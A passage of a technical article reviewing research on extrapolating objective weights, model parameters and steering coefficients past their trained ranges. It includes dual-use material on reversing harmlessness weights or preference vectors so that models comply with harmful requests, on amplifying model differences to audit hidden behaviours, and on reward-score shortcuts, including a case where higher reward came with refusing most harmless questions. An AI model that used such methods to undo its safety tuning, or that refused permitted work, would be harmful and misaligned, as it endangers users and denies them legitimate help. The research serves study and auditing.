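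Raising λ above one also brought little benefit for Zephyr-7b, an open chat model. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and scored the answers on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions across eight areas of knowledge. The score was close to its best at λ = 1. They also asked the model for help making a fake credit card. It complied at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its words began to run together. In this example the language degraded while the safety behaviour remained, the reverse of what happened with a negative weight on harmlessness.

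Extrapolation enlarges every difference between the two models, including the side effects of alignment. Zephyr's alignment training cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 36.47 to 12.74. Retraining with twice the penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, raised the score to 30.02. A λ above one would probably lower the score below 12.74, although Liu and colleagues report no maths test in that range.

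### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the negative-weight test on a newer model. Much of the later work on combining objectives excludes negative weights and weights above one. Lee and colleagues and *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) both restrict weights to the simplex, where they must be nonnegative and sum to one. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) let the system choose the weights, but only within the simplex. The system finds the weighting under which the response does worst, then improves the response for that weighting. *Merge and Guide* (2025) discusses negative coefficients, but for mixing parameters.

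The closest recent evidence comes from people who use negative weights to find faults. The company Goodfire proposed this approach in 2025. Its *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* explains that training can introduce behaviours so rare that ordinary tests miss them, and that exaggerating the difference between a model before and after training can make them common enough to see.

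In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. A careless comparison can leak information through the time it takes. Both the original and the fine-tuned model made this mistake so rarely that 2,000 attempts typically showed no failures. The researchers then combined the two models, with a weight of 1 + α on the original and −α on the fine-tuned one. At α = 4.5, which gives weights of 5.5 and −4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts (about 12%) failed.

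This result, from a newer model, supports the main finding of the 2024 test, since a model tuned to avoid a fault again contained enough information to elicit that fault. The test is narrower, though, because the model had to complete only one expression, which left little room for incoherence, and a parser checked for a single known mistake.

Between α = 3 and α = 4.5, the logarithm of the failure rate rose roughly in a straight line, before bending at higher values. Reichherzer and colleagues used the slope at a single point to estimate how often the models fail without amplification, and 37 of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Behaviour outside the simplex can therefore be predictable over a limited range, provided someone checks where that range ends.

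That stretch ends at different values of α in different models, because the same α produces a larger shift if fine-tuning changed the model more. Reichherzer and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original was a better common scale. When they plotted failure rates against it for six fine-tuned versions of one model, the curves roughly lined up. A limit on KL divergence may therefore transfer between fine-tuned versions better than a limit on the weights, at least when the original model and the task stay the same.

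More auditors are using related techniques. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes amplifying differences between models to look for hidden behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on the technique in the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These uses give developers a reason to keep negative weights available internally, even if they block them for customers. But amplification can miss some forms of failure. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved from single expressions to whole functions, the amplified models did not always reproduce every form.

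## What does a policy trained on a range of weights do outside it?

Given weights of (2, −1), a preference-conditioned policy passes them through a network trained only on weights between 0 and 1, and that training doesn't constrain its output outside that range. Multi-objective decoding, by contrast, still follows a formula at these weights, doubling one model's log-probability and subtracting the other's.

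### How the policy learns to use the weights

In each training episode, the policy receives a weight vector from the simplex, and the training program uses the same vector to combine the rewards. The program then adjusts the policy to make actions with a high combined reward more likely.

In the version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues use, a second network called the critic also receives the weights and predicts how much reward the policy will earn on each objective. An action's advantage on an objective is how much better its results were than the critic predicted. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 on the first objective and −1 on the second. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the weighted advantage is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, so training makes the action more likely. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), it is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so training makes the action less likely. The policy can fit both updates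 only by learning to act differently for different weights.

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) describes an earlier design. Its network takes the current state and the weights, and predicts the future reward on every objective for each possible action. The agent can then use the same weights to sum the predictions for each action, and choose the action with the largest total. The sum is exact for any weights, including (2, −1), but the predictions may be inaccurate.

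### Why training leaves the outside open

Suppose a network has to learn a quantity that equals the first weight, w₁. It could learn w₁ itself, or 1 − w₂, since the two are equal whenever the weights sum to one. It could also learn w₁ plus a term that is zero unless w₂ is negative. No training example from the simplex can distinguish these three functions, but they give different results elsewhere:

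| Weights | w₁ | 1 − w₂ | w₁ + 5 × max(0, −w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| (70, 30) | 70 | −29 | 70 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Training on weights that sum to one doesn't determine even a linear model's output at other totals. Suppose the model is a·w₁ + b·w₂ + c. When the weights sum to one, w₂ = 1 − w₁, so the output is (a − b)·w₁ + (b + c). Training can establish a − b and b + c, but not b itself, and at any other total s the output contains an extra b × (s − 1).

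The result then depends on the initial coefficients. Each step of plain gradient descent changes (a, b, c) by a multiple of (w₁, w₂, 1), so it changes a + b − c by a multiple of w₁ + w₂ − 1, which is zero everywhere in the simplex. So a + b − c keeps its initial value, k, throughout training. Once the model has learned the right answer on the simplex, its output at (2, 2) is 1 + k. If all three coefficients start at zero, the output is 1, which matches neither of the first two columns. If they start at random values, the output could be almost anything.

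The vector (2, −1) is different because its entries still sum to one. All linear models that agree on the simplex also agree there, which is why the first two columns both give 2. The difficulty is ordinary extrapolation. Real networks aren't linear, and a curve that fits well between 0 and 1 can take any value beyond 1. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. A unit that computes max(0, −w₂) outputs zero for every vector in the simplex, so training never adjusts it. At (2, −1) its output becomes positive, and its effect (the 5 in the table) may be left over from the network's random starting values.

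The two cases also differ in whether the network has already learned the best policy. Without a KL penalty, (70, 30) has the same best policy as (0.7, 0.3), which the network has learned, but nothing in training taught it to treat the two inputs alike. At (2, −1), the best policy may be one that no training episode rewarded. A policy trained on helpfulness and harmlessness has learned at (1, 0) to disregard harm, but not to seek it. Developers could resolve this by including negative weights in training, but they would then be rewarding the model for harmful answers.

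A design called GPI-PD avoids giving the network unfamiliar weights. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) describes how the agent keeps a set of weight vectors from training and makes predictions only for those. The agent then uses the requested weights to compare the predictions and takes the best action. At (2, −1) it would choose among behaviours learned inside the simplex. It is guaranteed to do at least as well by the requested weights as any single policy in the set (a later section discusses such bounds), but doing well by those weights can still mean doing more harm.

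### What the tests of generalisation cover

Several studies test policies on preferences that were missing from training. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing extrapolation. It uses six simulated robot tasks with competing goals, such as moving fast and saving energy. The policies learned from recorded runs, each labelled with a preference. For one test, the researchers removed runs from the middle of the preference range. For the other, they removed runs from both ends, so a policy had to handle more extreme preferences than any in its data.

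The paper's own method, also called MODULI, plans by generating a sequence of future states. Given a preference missing from the training data, the basic version produced roughly the plan it would for the nearest preference in the data, much as if it had clipped the input. The full version therefore adds a network that learns how plans change as the preference changes. For a missing preference, it starts from the nearest one in the data and adds that change, scaled by the distance, which amounts to extending a local trend in a straight line.

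Yuan and colleagues measured the squared distance between the rewards earned at the missing preferences and a prediction of the best achievable rewards, so lower is better. These are the results for policies trained on expert runs, with an older method, MORvS, for comparison:

| Task | MODULI, gaps | MODULI, ends removed | MORvS, ends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 140 | 250 | 370 |
| HalfCheetah | 70 | 170 | 290 |
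| Hopper | 220 | 2,420 | 1,370 |
| Swimmer | 6 | 10 | 39 |
| Walker2d | 150 | 280 | 1,450 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,280 | 2,380 | 2,240 |

MODULI did worse in all six tasks when the ends were missing, by a factor of between 1.7 (Swimmer) and 11 (Hopper). The two tests cover different preferences, so some of the difference may be because extreme preferences are harder to satisfy. But on both Hopper tasks MODULI also no longer beat the older method, so the straight-line correction isn't reliable even over this distance. Yuan and colleagues say it extends the range only "slightly". Some of the older methods failed outright. One that only imitated the recorded runs earned very low rewards at missing preferences, and its behavior bore little relation to the weights. All of these results are for valid preferences inside the simplex.

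In work on language models, "unseen preferences" can refer to a much easier test. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a Llama model on eleven weightings of two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They then sampled four sets of new weightings and found no obvious loss of performance when trading off helpfulness against either humour or harmlessness. They define unseen preferences as vectors in the simplex that were absent from training, and they note that the test is one of interpolation because training included both corners.

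They also say that the model handles new preferences that "significantly differ" from those in training. That seems too strong, because with a grid in steps of 0.1, any new weighting of two objectives is within 0.05 of a trained one. The result is good evidence that the model doesn't behave strangely between grid points, but it is almost no evidence of how the model behaves at (1.5, −0.5).

Their training method also changes what such a vector would mean. It maximises the weighted reward but also penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights. At (2, −1), maximising the weighted reward would push the second reward down without limit, while the penalty would pull it towards −1. The formula given earlier for the best policy doesn't describe this combined objective.

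De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether a policy responds to its weights at all. They trained agents on three video games and ran them at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors in the simplex. For each objective, they calculated the rank correlation between its weight and the reward earned on it. The correlation is 1 if more weight always brought more reward and −1 if it always brought less.

In Tetris the three correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In a battle-arena game they were 0.74 for experience points, 0.52 for avoiding death and only 0.06 for towers, so the tower weight had almost no effect. In Snake, an objective concerned with corpses had a correlation of −0.66. Giving it more weight generally produced less of its reward, which the researchers suggest may be due to how they designed the reward. If that trend continued below zero, a negative weight would increase the reward it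 was meant to reduce.

A developer who relied on expected utility could easily miss this. In the battle-arena game, an agent with no weight input scored 2.31 on that measure, while the agent that responded to its weights scored 1.69. Some objectives also stopped responding above a certain weight, so a trend measured over part of the range may not continue even to the corner.

None of these three studies tested a weight vector outside the simplex. The closest thing to evidence about (2, −1) is the missing-ends test in simulated robots, but those policies had to extrapolate a shorter distance, and no weight changed sign.

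### Gaps inside the simplex

A policy can also perform badly at weights that are nominally in its trained range. Bonin and colleagues found a common training shortcut that causes this. Many agents store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly. If a robot aims for one spot and reaches another, the training program can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot, so the agent can learn from the failure. Some researchers have applied the same idea to preferences. If an agent was asked to balance speed and energy equally but mostly achieved speed, the program changes the stored weights to match what the agent achieved.

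For example, a simulated hopping robot falls over within a few dozen steps early in training, whatever weights it receives. The program relabels every request with the trade-off that matches the robot's brief movement before the fall. The network therefore keeps training on the same narrow group of weights, even though the requests covered the whole simplex.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine tasks. It clearly did harm in 19 of the 36 combinations, by as much as four standard deviations, and helped in one. They counted a preference as abandoned if the policy achieved less than 90% of what it achieved for that preference without relabelling. In the harmed cases, abandoned preferences made up an average of 69% of the simplex.

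In 34 of the 36 combinations, the networks' prediction errors were smaller on relabelled data than on the original requests, so the usual warning sign of larger errors was missing. The networks fit their data well, but the data covered too little of the simplex.

On one hopping task, relabelling half of the stored steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them did severe harm. Keeping a modest number of the original requests was enough to preserve coverage. The repair therefore mixes the requested weights with the achieved ones, three parts to one, instead of replacing them. This cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6% and brought 16 of the 19 harmed cases back to normal, but it made one previously unaffected case worse. The experiments cover only simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, so it isn't clear how often language models have the same problem.

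They also found a fault in the step that keeps relabelled weights inside the simplex. The standard method clips negative scores to zero and divides by the total. Energy use is penalised, so its score is always negative and it never gets any weight in the relabelled data. For example, speed and energy scores of (3, −2) and (3, −0.1) both become (1, 0). On the four tasks with such a penalty, between 86% and 100% of the relabelled vectors had this fault. Rescaling each score to its own range removed the harm completely on one of these tasks. A range check would not have caught the fault, because every clipped vector was inside the simplex.

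Another way to protect coverage is to look during training for weights where the model does poorly. Lee and colleagues found that no fixed way of drawing weights suited every pair of objectives, so they used an adversarial method to adjust the sampling. In each round, the program samples some weights, scores the model's answers, and shifts the sampling towards weights with low combined scores. It then trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution.

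On one set of assistant prompts, the lowest combined reward across weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76 for Lee and colleagues' method and 0.41 for the best rival. For humour and helpfulness, it was 1.08 and 0.67. On summarising, a rival that merges several models did better on this measure. The rivals differ from the new method in other ways too, but results also got worse when Lee and colleagues replaced only the adversary with fixed sampling, especially for humour and helpfulness.

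The adversary can choose only distributions over weights in the simplex. It can therefore find weights there that training has neglected, but not weights outside the simplex, such as (2, −1).

### Weights as numbers and weights as text

The effect of an out-of-range weight depends partly on the form in which the network receives it. A network that receives the weights as numbers multiplies them by its learned parameters. If it was trained on weights like (0.7, 0.3) and a program sends (70, 30), their direct contribution to the first layer is a hundred times as large. That can outweigh the rest of the input, so a robot might hardly respond to its own position.

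A language model given the prompt "Be 150% harmless, −50% helpful" doesn't multiply anything by those weights. It receives them as tokens, and the token for a large number isn't itself larger. The model's internal values therefore don't have to become extreme, but the model also doesn't have to treat 150% as one and a half times 100%. It might treat 150% as emphasis, read it as 100%, or ignore it as a mistake. It has probably seen phrases like "give 150%" in ordinary text, where they mean "try very hard", and that meaning could easily affect its response more than the arithmetic does.

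There is some evidence that these models learn to interpret the instruction rather than just memorise particular strings. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives, then changed only the words at the start of the prompt to name another pair. With the same prompts, the trained model covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the original model's. The test by He and colleagues also supports this, since any weighting between steps of 0.1 needs more decimal places than the model saw in training. However, both tests used valid weights.

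The rest of the prompt also affects how the model responds to the weights. Lee and colleagues add a passage that describes each objective and explains that higher weights mean higher priority. Without it, the model covered less of the range near the extremes. By that explanation, a weight of −50% on helpfulness would presumably mean very low priority, whereas in the weighted sum it would favor unhelpful answers. They also suggest that a long user prompt competes with the weights for influence over the response. The same percentages may have less effect on a long request than on a short one.

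A developer can test some of this with little effort by comparing answers to "70% harmless, 30% helpful" with answers to "140% harmless, 60% helpful". If the model has learned to use the proportions, the answers should be similar. No comparable test exists for −50%, because it has no equivalent valid weighting. If users write the percentages themselves, the software also has to find the numbers in the text before it can check them.

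Panacea, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues used for comparison, inserts the weights into the small set of parameters added during fine-tuning, where each weight scales one component of the change to the model. A weight of 2 doubles that component and a weight of −1 reverses it, so an out-of-range weight produces parameters that no training run used.

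## What happens when model parameters are extrapolated beyond a trained model?

In one experiment, researchers extended the line from one model's parameters to another's by 25 times its length and got a better model. With a different pair of models, extending the line by at most half its length made the output collapse. The coefficient alone is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome, which depends on how far the parameters actually move and what changed between the two models.

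### Continuing the line past an aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report both results in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, which introduces a method called ExPO. It starts with two models. The first, θ₀, has learned to follow instructions from example answers. The second, θ₁, is the result of training θ₀ further on human preferences. ExPO computes a third:

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀).

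Here α sets the length of the extra step and is different from the steering coefficient, which is also written α. If preference training moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.54, α = 0.5 moves it on to 0.56, which is 1.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₀. Decoding-time realignment at λ = 1.5 applies the same coefficients to the predictions of two running models, whereas ExPO applies them once to the parameters, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

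The idea came from interpolating between such models. A model with parameters between θ₀ and θ₁ usually gets a reward between theirs, so Zheng and colleagues reasoned that θ₁ might itself lie between θ₀ and a better model further along the same line.

Their argument for this is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats a curve as straight over a short distance. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model with parameters θ satisfies human preferences, and let Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀. Then

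Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α × ∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ.

The last product is the slope of Ω at θ₁ in the direction of the line. The step helps if it is short enough for the approximation to hold and the slope is positive, meaning Ω is still rising where training stopped. Zheng and colleagues expect both conditions to hold in most cases. The KL penalty keeps θ₁ close to θ₀, and training presumably raised Ω throughout and stopped before Ω reached its maximum.

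The penalty also gives a more exact reason to expect a positive slope, because where the reward minus the penalty is highest, the reward must still be rising as fast as the penalty. If the reward is roughly linear near θ₀ and the KL divergence roughly quadratic, multiplying Δθ by 1 + α gives the best model for a penalty of β/(1 + α). Under those assumptions, ExPO weakens the penalty without retraining, as decoding-time realignment does, and has the same drawbacks.

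### Where the approximation stops holding

The first-order argument ignores curvature. Suppose the true gain from a step is 0.4α − 0.4α². The gain peaks at 0.1 when α = 0.5, returns to zero at α = 1, and falls to −0.8 at α = 2. The slope at θ₁, 0.4, isn't enough to locate the peak, so finding it requires measuring the gain at several values of α.

A neural network's output can curve as its parameters are extrapolated along a straight line, because each layer multiplies its parameters by an input that earlier layers have also changed. If a layer's parameters are W₀ + tΔW and its input is x₀ + tΔx, its output includes the term t²ΔWΔx. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this term in a trained model and found it negligible. But when t is five times as large, the term is 25 times as large, while the linear change is only five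 times as large.

The effect can also compound from layer to layer. If training makes each layer's output 2% larger in a 32-layer network, the final output grows by a factor of about 1.9. Multiplying the change in the final output by five would give a factor of 5.4, but multiplying the parameter change by five makes each layer's output 10% larger, which gives a factor of 21. Real networks rescale their activations between layers, so their outputs don't grow this simply. Still, compounding is probably why the parameter mix at (5, −4) produced one repeated word while the combined predictions stayed mostly fluent.

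### What ExPO did for twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tested values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the one that produced the highest-scoring answers according to a separate reward model. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 judges how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's own. The largest gain was 10.1 points, from 36.1% to 46.2%, for InternLM2-20B.

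These gains are smaller on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. InternLM2-20B gained only 2.4 points on that measure, and the average gain across the twelve models fell from 4.4 points to 2.1. For seven of the models, the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so the results don't show at what α those models would start to get worse.

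Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled test that is more informative about how far to extrapolate. They trained copies of one starting model on different shares of the same preference data, then searched for the best α for each copy.

| Share of data | Best α | Win rate before | Win rate after | Length-corrected win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 8 | 5.9% | 17.9% | 16.3% |
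| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% | 18.0% | 20.2% |

The best α falls by a factor of more than 80 from the first row to the last. α measures the step relative to the distance the model has already moved in training. A model that has seen 5% of the data has presumably moved very little, so a coefficient of 25 can be a modest change. The same coefficient would be a far longer step for the fully trained model, and these results give no evidence that the model would still work after it.

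After extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data scored highest, at 22.7% compared with 18.0% for the fully trained model. With the length correction, the gap was smaller, at 21.3% compared with 20.2%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 5% or 10% of the data is too little to give an accurate direction. With 40%, they suspect that the model had begun to learn shortcuts, especially that longer answers are preferred. The preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens, and the rejected ones averaged 277.

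ExPO amplifies any shortcut a model learned in training, along with the other changes training made. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small α made the answers much longer without a sustained rise in reward. Training the 20% model for more epochs or with a higher learning rate raised its reward somewhat before extrapolation, but it also made the model prone to long answers at small α, and its best extrapolated reward was lower than with the default settings.

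### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

Zheng and colleagues also tried four pairs of models that don't fit the recipe, again with α between 0.1 and 0.5. None of the pairs produced a better model.

Extrapolating past the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, along the line from the base model, lowered the reward. Zheng and colleagues think this is because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, which doesn't by itself move it towards what people prefer. The line still represents a real change in behaviour, but extending it doesn't raise Ω.

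Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models caused the collapse mentioned at the start. Subtracting one model's parameters from another's makes sense only if each parameter has roughly the same function in both. Two networks with different histories can behave similarly using different internal parts, and then the difference between their parameters doesn't represent a change in behaviour.

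The other two pairs were successive versions of OpenChat and of Google's Gemma. The models in each pair shared a base, but the newer one was apparently not trained from the older one. Extrapolation didn't help, even where the newer model was better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that performance may peak somewhere between the parameters of two such models and already be falling at the newer one. Comparing only the two models can't rule this out, because the newer one can still outperform the older one after such a peak.

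### Separate directions for helpfulness and harmlessness

ExPO has one coefficient for everything that preference training changed. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, give the user one coefficient per objective. They train four models from the same starting point: one on judgements of which answer is more helpful, one on the same judgements with the labels swapped, and two more in the same way for harmlessness. Subtracting the model with swapped labels from its counterpart gives a preference vector φ for each objective. The final model is

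θ = θ_base + η_helpful × φ_helpful + η_harmless × φ_harmless,

where the two η coefficients can be any numbers. Changing them takes seconds and needs no retraining.

The default setting that Liang and colleagues recommend, η = 1, already extrapolates to a model that no training run produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from the base to the helpful and unhelpful models had a cosine similarity of −0.71, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. If the two models are equally far from the base, η = 1 moves the model about 1.85 times as far from the base as the trained helpful model. If the directions were also exactly opposite, η = 1 would move it twice as far, and η = 0.5 would reproduce the helpful model.

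Varying both coefficients from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B moved the helpfulness and harmlessness scores smoothly in the expected directions. Negative values reversed the effect, which the paper notes is useful for neutral preferences such as how wordy an answer should be. Reversing harmlessness makes the model more harmful. A finer test from 0.5 to 1.5 found mild trade-offs, since increasing one vector's coefficient didn't consistently improve the other score.

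When Liang and colleagues raised both coefficients together, the scores peaked near 1.0. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, held up while the coefficients stayed in what they call a reasonable range. They describe the behaviour between 0 and 1 as predictable. The peak near 1.0 probably depends on how long the four models trained, just as the best α did for ExPO, so another set of vectors may peak elsewhere.

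*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a similar construction to generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. One vector makes the surrounding vehicles more hostile, and a second makes them more realistic. Ordinary mixing can only produce models on the line between the two expert models, while scaling the vectors separately allows a search for better trade-offs off that line.

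### Subtracting a behaviour

Preference vectors are based on task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) described in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the change in a model's parameters from training on a task. Adding the vector to the original model gives it the ability to do the task, and subtracting the vector is supposed to remove that ability. Subtraction moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction from training, to values that no training run reached.

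To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues trained it on highly toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed within 0.5 points of the original. Training the model directly to make toxic text less likely damaged its ordinary language too much, and training it on non-toxic text reduced toxicity less than subtraction did. In an image classifier, subtracting a task vector cut accuracy on the target task by 45.8 percentage points, with little loss on a control task.

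*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity in a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. A vector from training on toxic text also contains changes that further training on any text would produce, and subtracting the vector removes those too. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with vectors from seven models trained on unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only what is unique to the toxic one. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

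According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a larger coefficient generally strengthens the intended effect but risks severe interference with the model's other abilities.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Several newer studies apply extrapolation to models trained on maths or programming by reinforcement learning, where a program checks each answer. Wang and colleagues found that most parameters follow a nearly straight path during such training. For over 70% of them, a straight line explained more than 70% of the variation over time. When the same base model learned from example answers instead, the typical figure was around 40%. That may be another reason why extrapolating from a base model to its instruction-tuned version failed, because if the path bends, a line between its ends doesn't reliably predict where it goes next.

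When parameters follow a nearly straight path during training, developers can predict a later model from two earlier ones. Wang and colleagues projected the parameters forward from the models at steps 0 and 300 and tested each projection on competition maths problems. Accuracy rose until the projection reached about step 900, which is equivalent to a weight of 3 on the step-300 model and −2 on the step-0 model, and then declined. They attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the distance projected.

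*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) measured how such errors accumulate by comparing extrapolated parameters with those produced by continued training. The extrapolation used only the first 75 steps of training a small maths model. At step 100, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual parameter changes was 0.72. By step 500, it had fallen to 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the actual one. The extrapolated parameters were therefore no longer a good prediction of the trained ones, although the extrapolated model could still perform well.

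Wang and colleagues limit the drift by alternating real training with extrapolation, so that each extrapolation uses a newly measured direction. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, a model passed 38% accuracy on the maths problems after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training. Each extrapolation has to be followed by training that can correct it, which a user who sets a coefficient at run time does not have.

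In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng (a different Zheng), Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained two programming models from the same starting point and extrapolated past both ends of the line between them. A loose reward accepted any program that passed small tests, and a strict reward also required it to pass large ones within time and memory limits. The difference between the two models is therefore a direction from slow programs to fast ones. With α = 0 for the loose model and α = 1 for the strict one, the share of hard problems solved by the 32-billion-parameter model barely changed between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. As α increased over that range, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers.

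Further out, the model more often failed to finish its answer within the token limit, and the solve rate dropped. The usable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, whose output was mostly unreadable below α = −1. A step can still achieve its purpose after it has started to damage the model in other ways. On problems that both models still solved, the larger model at α = 2 wrote programs that ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's.

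### Direction, distance and what the score leaves out

The programming models can be usefully compared with the OpenChat pair because in both cases neither model was trained from the other. The programming models shared a starting point and training tasks and differed only in how strict the reward was, so extrapolating between them extended one identifiable change. Nobody controlled what changed between the OpenChat releases. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also had a different aim from ExPO. They wanted more of a particular behaviour and got it, along with more wrong answers, whereas ExPO is meant to make the model better overall, which is harder for a single direction to achieve.

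A controlled difference between two models doesn't guarantee that extrapolating beyond them will work well. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues also mixed a model that was better at solving problems on the first attempt with one that was better when given many attempts. Mixtures between the two behaved as expected, but extrapolating beyond them brought only modest gains. Good results from interpolation are therefore weak evidence about how extrapolation will perform.

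How far parameters can usefully be extrapolated depends on the model. The successful ExPO steps ranged from α = 0.1 to α = 25, and the researchers chose each value through a search in which they generated answers and scored them. That search is the evidence that these values work, and untested values have no such evidence.

The search for α optimises only what the reward score measures. ExPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama 3 model from 29.2% to 32.7%, but the same step cut its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 67.3% to 59.6%. GSM8K accuracy fell for six of the twelve models, but for Zephyr-7b-beta, whose maths had suffered in preference training, α = 0.1 raised accuracy from 11.4% to 27.3%. Such a large gain from such a small step may have more to do with how the model sets out its answers than with its ability at maths. The reward score did not predict this gain or the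 Llama 3 model's loss.

A clearer warning comes from a second set of preference vectors, which Liang and colleagues made from models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a reward model's score directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors scored higher than the originals on both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25). But on 817 harmless questions, the average refusal score, which runs from 0 (answers) to 1 (refuses), rose from 0.10 to 0.70. Choosing between the two models by reward would therefore have favoured the one that refuses most harmless questions. The PPO vectors were also hard to reproduce. Across repeated training runs, the helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.26, compared with 0.999 for the originals.

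An overall score can stay stable while results on individual problems change. On the line through the programming models, both between and beyond them, the solve rate barely changed over a wide range of α, yet 47% of the hard problems were solvable at some values of α and not at others. If the same happened with dangerous requests, a model could keep its overall refusal rate while starting to comply with some requests it used to refuse.

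Zheng and colleagues evaluated ExPO on benchmarks that don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and they recommend further safety training and filters before deployment. Safety tests on θ₁ don't show whether θ₂ is safe, because every value of α produces different parameters. A developer who picks one value can test the resulting model before release, but letting users choose the value means offering a range of models, most of which nobody has run.

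## What do large and sign-reversed steering coefficients do?

As a steering coefficient grows, the output depends more on the steering vector and less on the prompt, until the model produces similar text whatever the user asks. Reversing the sign often reverses the intended change in behaviour, but a large negative coefficient still damages the text. The behaviour that a negative coefficient produces depends on the examples the developers used to build the vector.

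### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how α should affect the output in a model much simpler than a real one. Its vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, such as lowercase letters, uppercase letters and Greek letters. The context, meaning the text before the next token, contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on which concept the context comes from, and is highest when that concept is the token's own. The model stores a list of numbers for each context and turns it into next-token scores with a single multiplication, so no further layers follow the point of steering. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of tokens.

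The steering vector is the average list for contexts that show the target concept, minus the average list for contexts that don't. Adding αv then changes the probability of each token z to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(α × M(z)),

where p(z) is the unsteered probability. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the best policy, with M(z) as the reward and α as the weight divided by β. A very large α therefore does what a very large weight does, and concentrates the output on whatever scores highest.

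Suppose that we steer towards joy and that only four tokens are possible:

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "the" (M = 0) | "sad" (M = −1) | Both joyful tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0% | 0.2% | 28% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 21% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% | 40% | 1% | 60% |
| 3 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |

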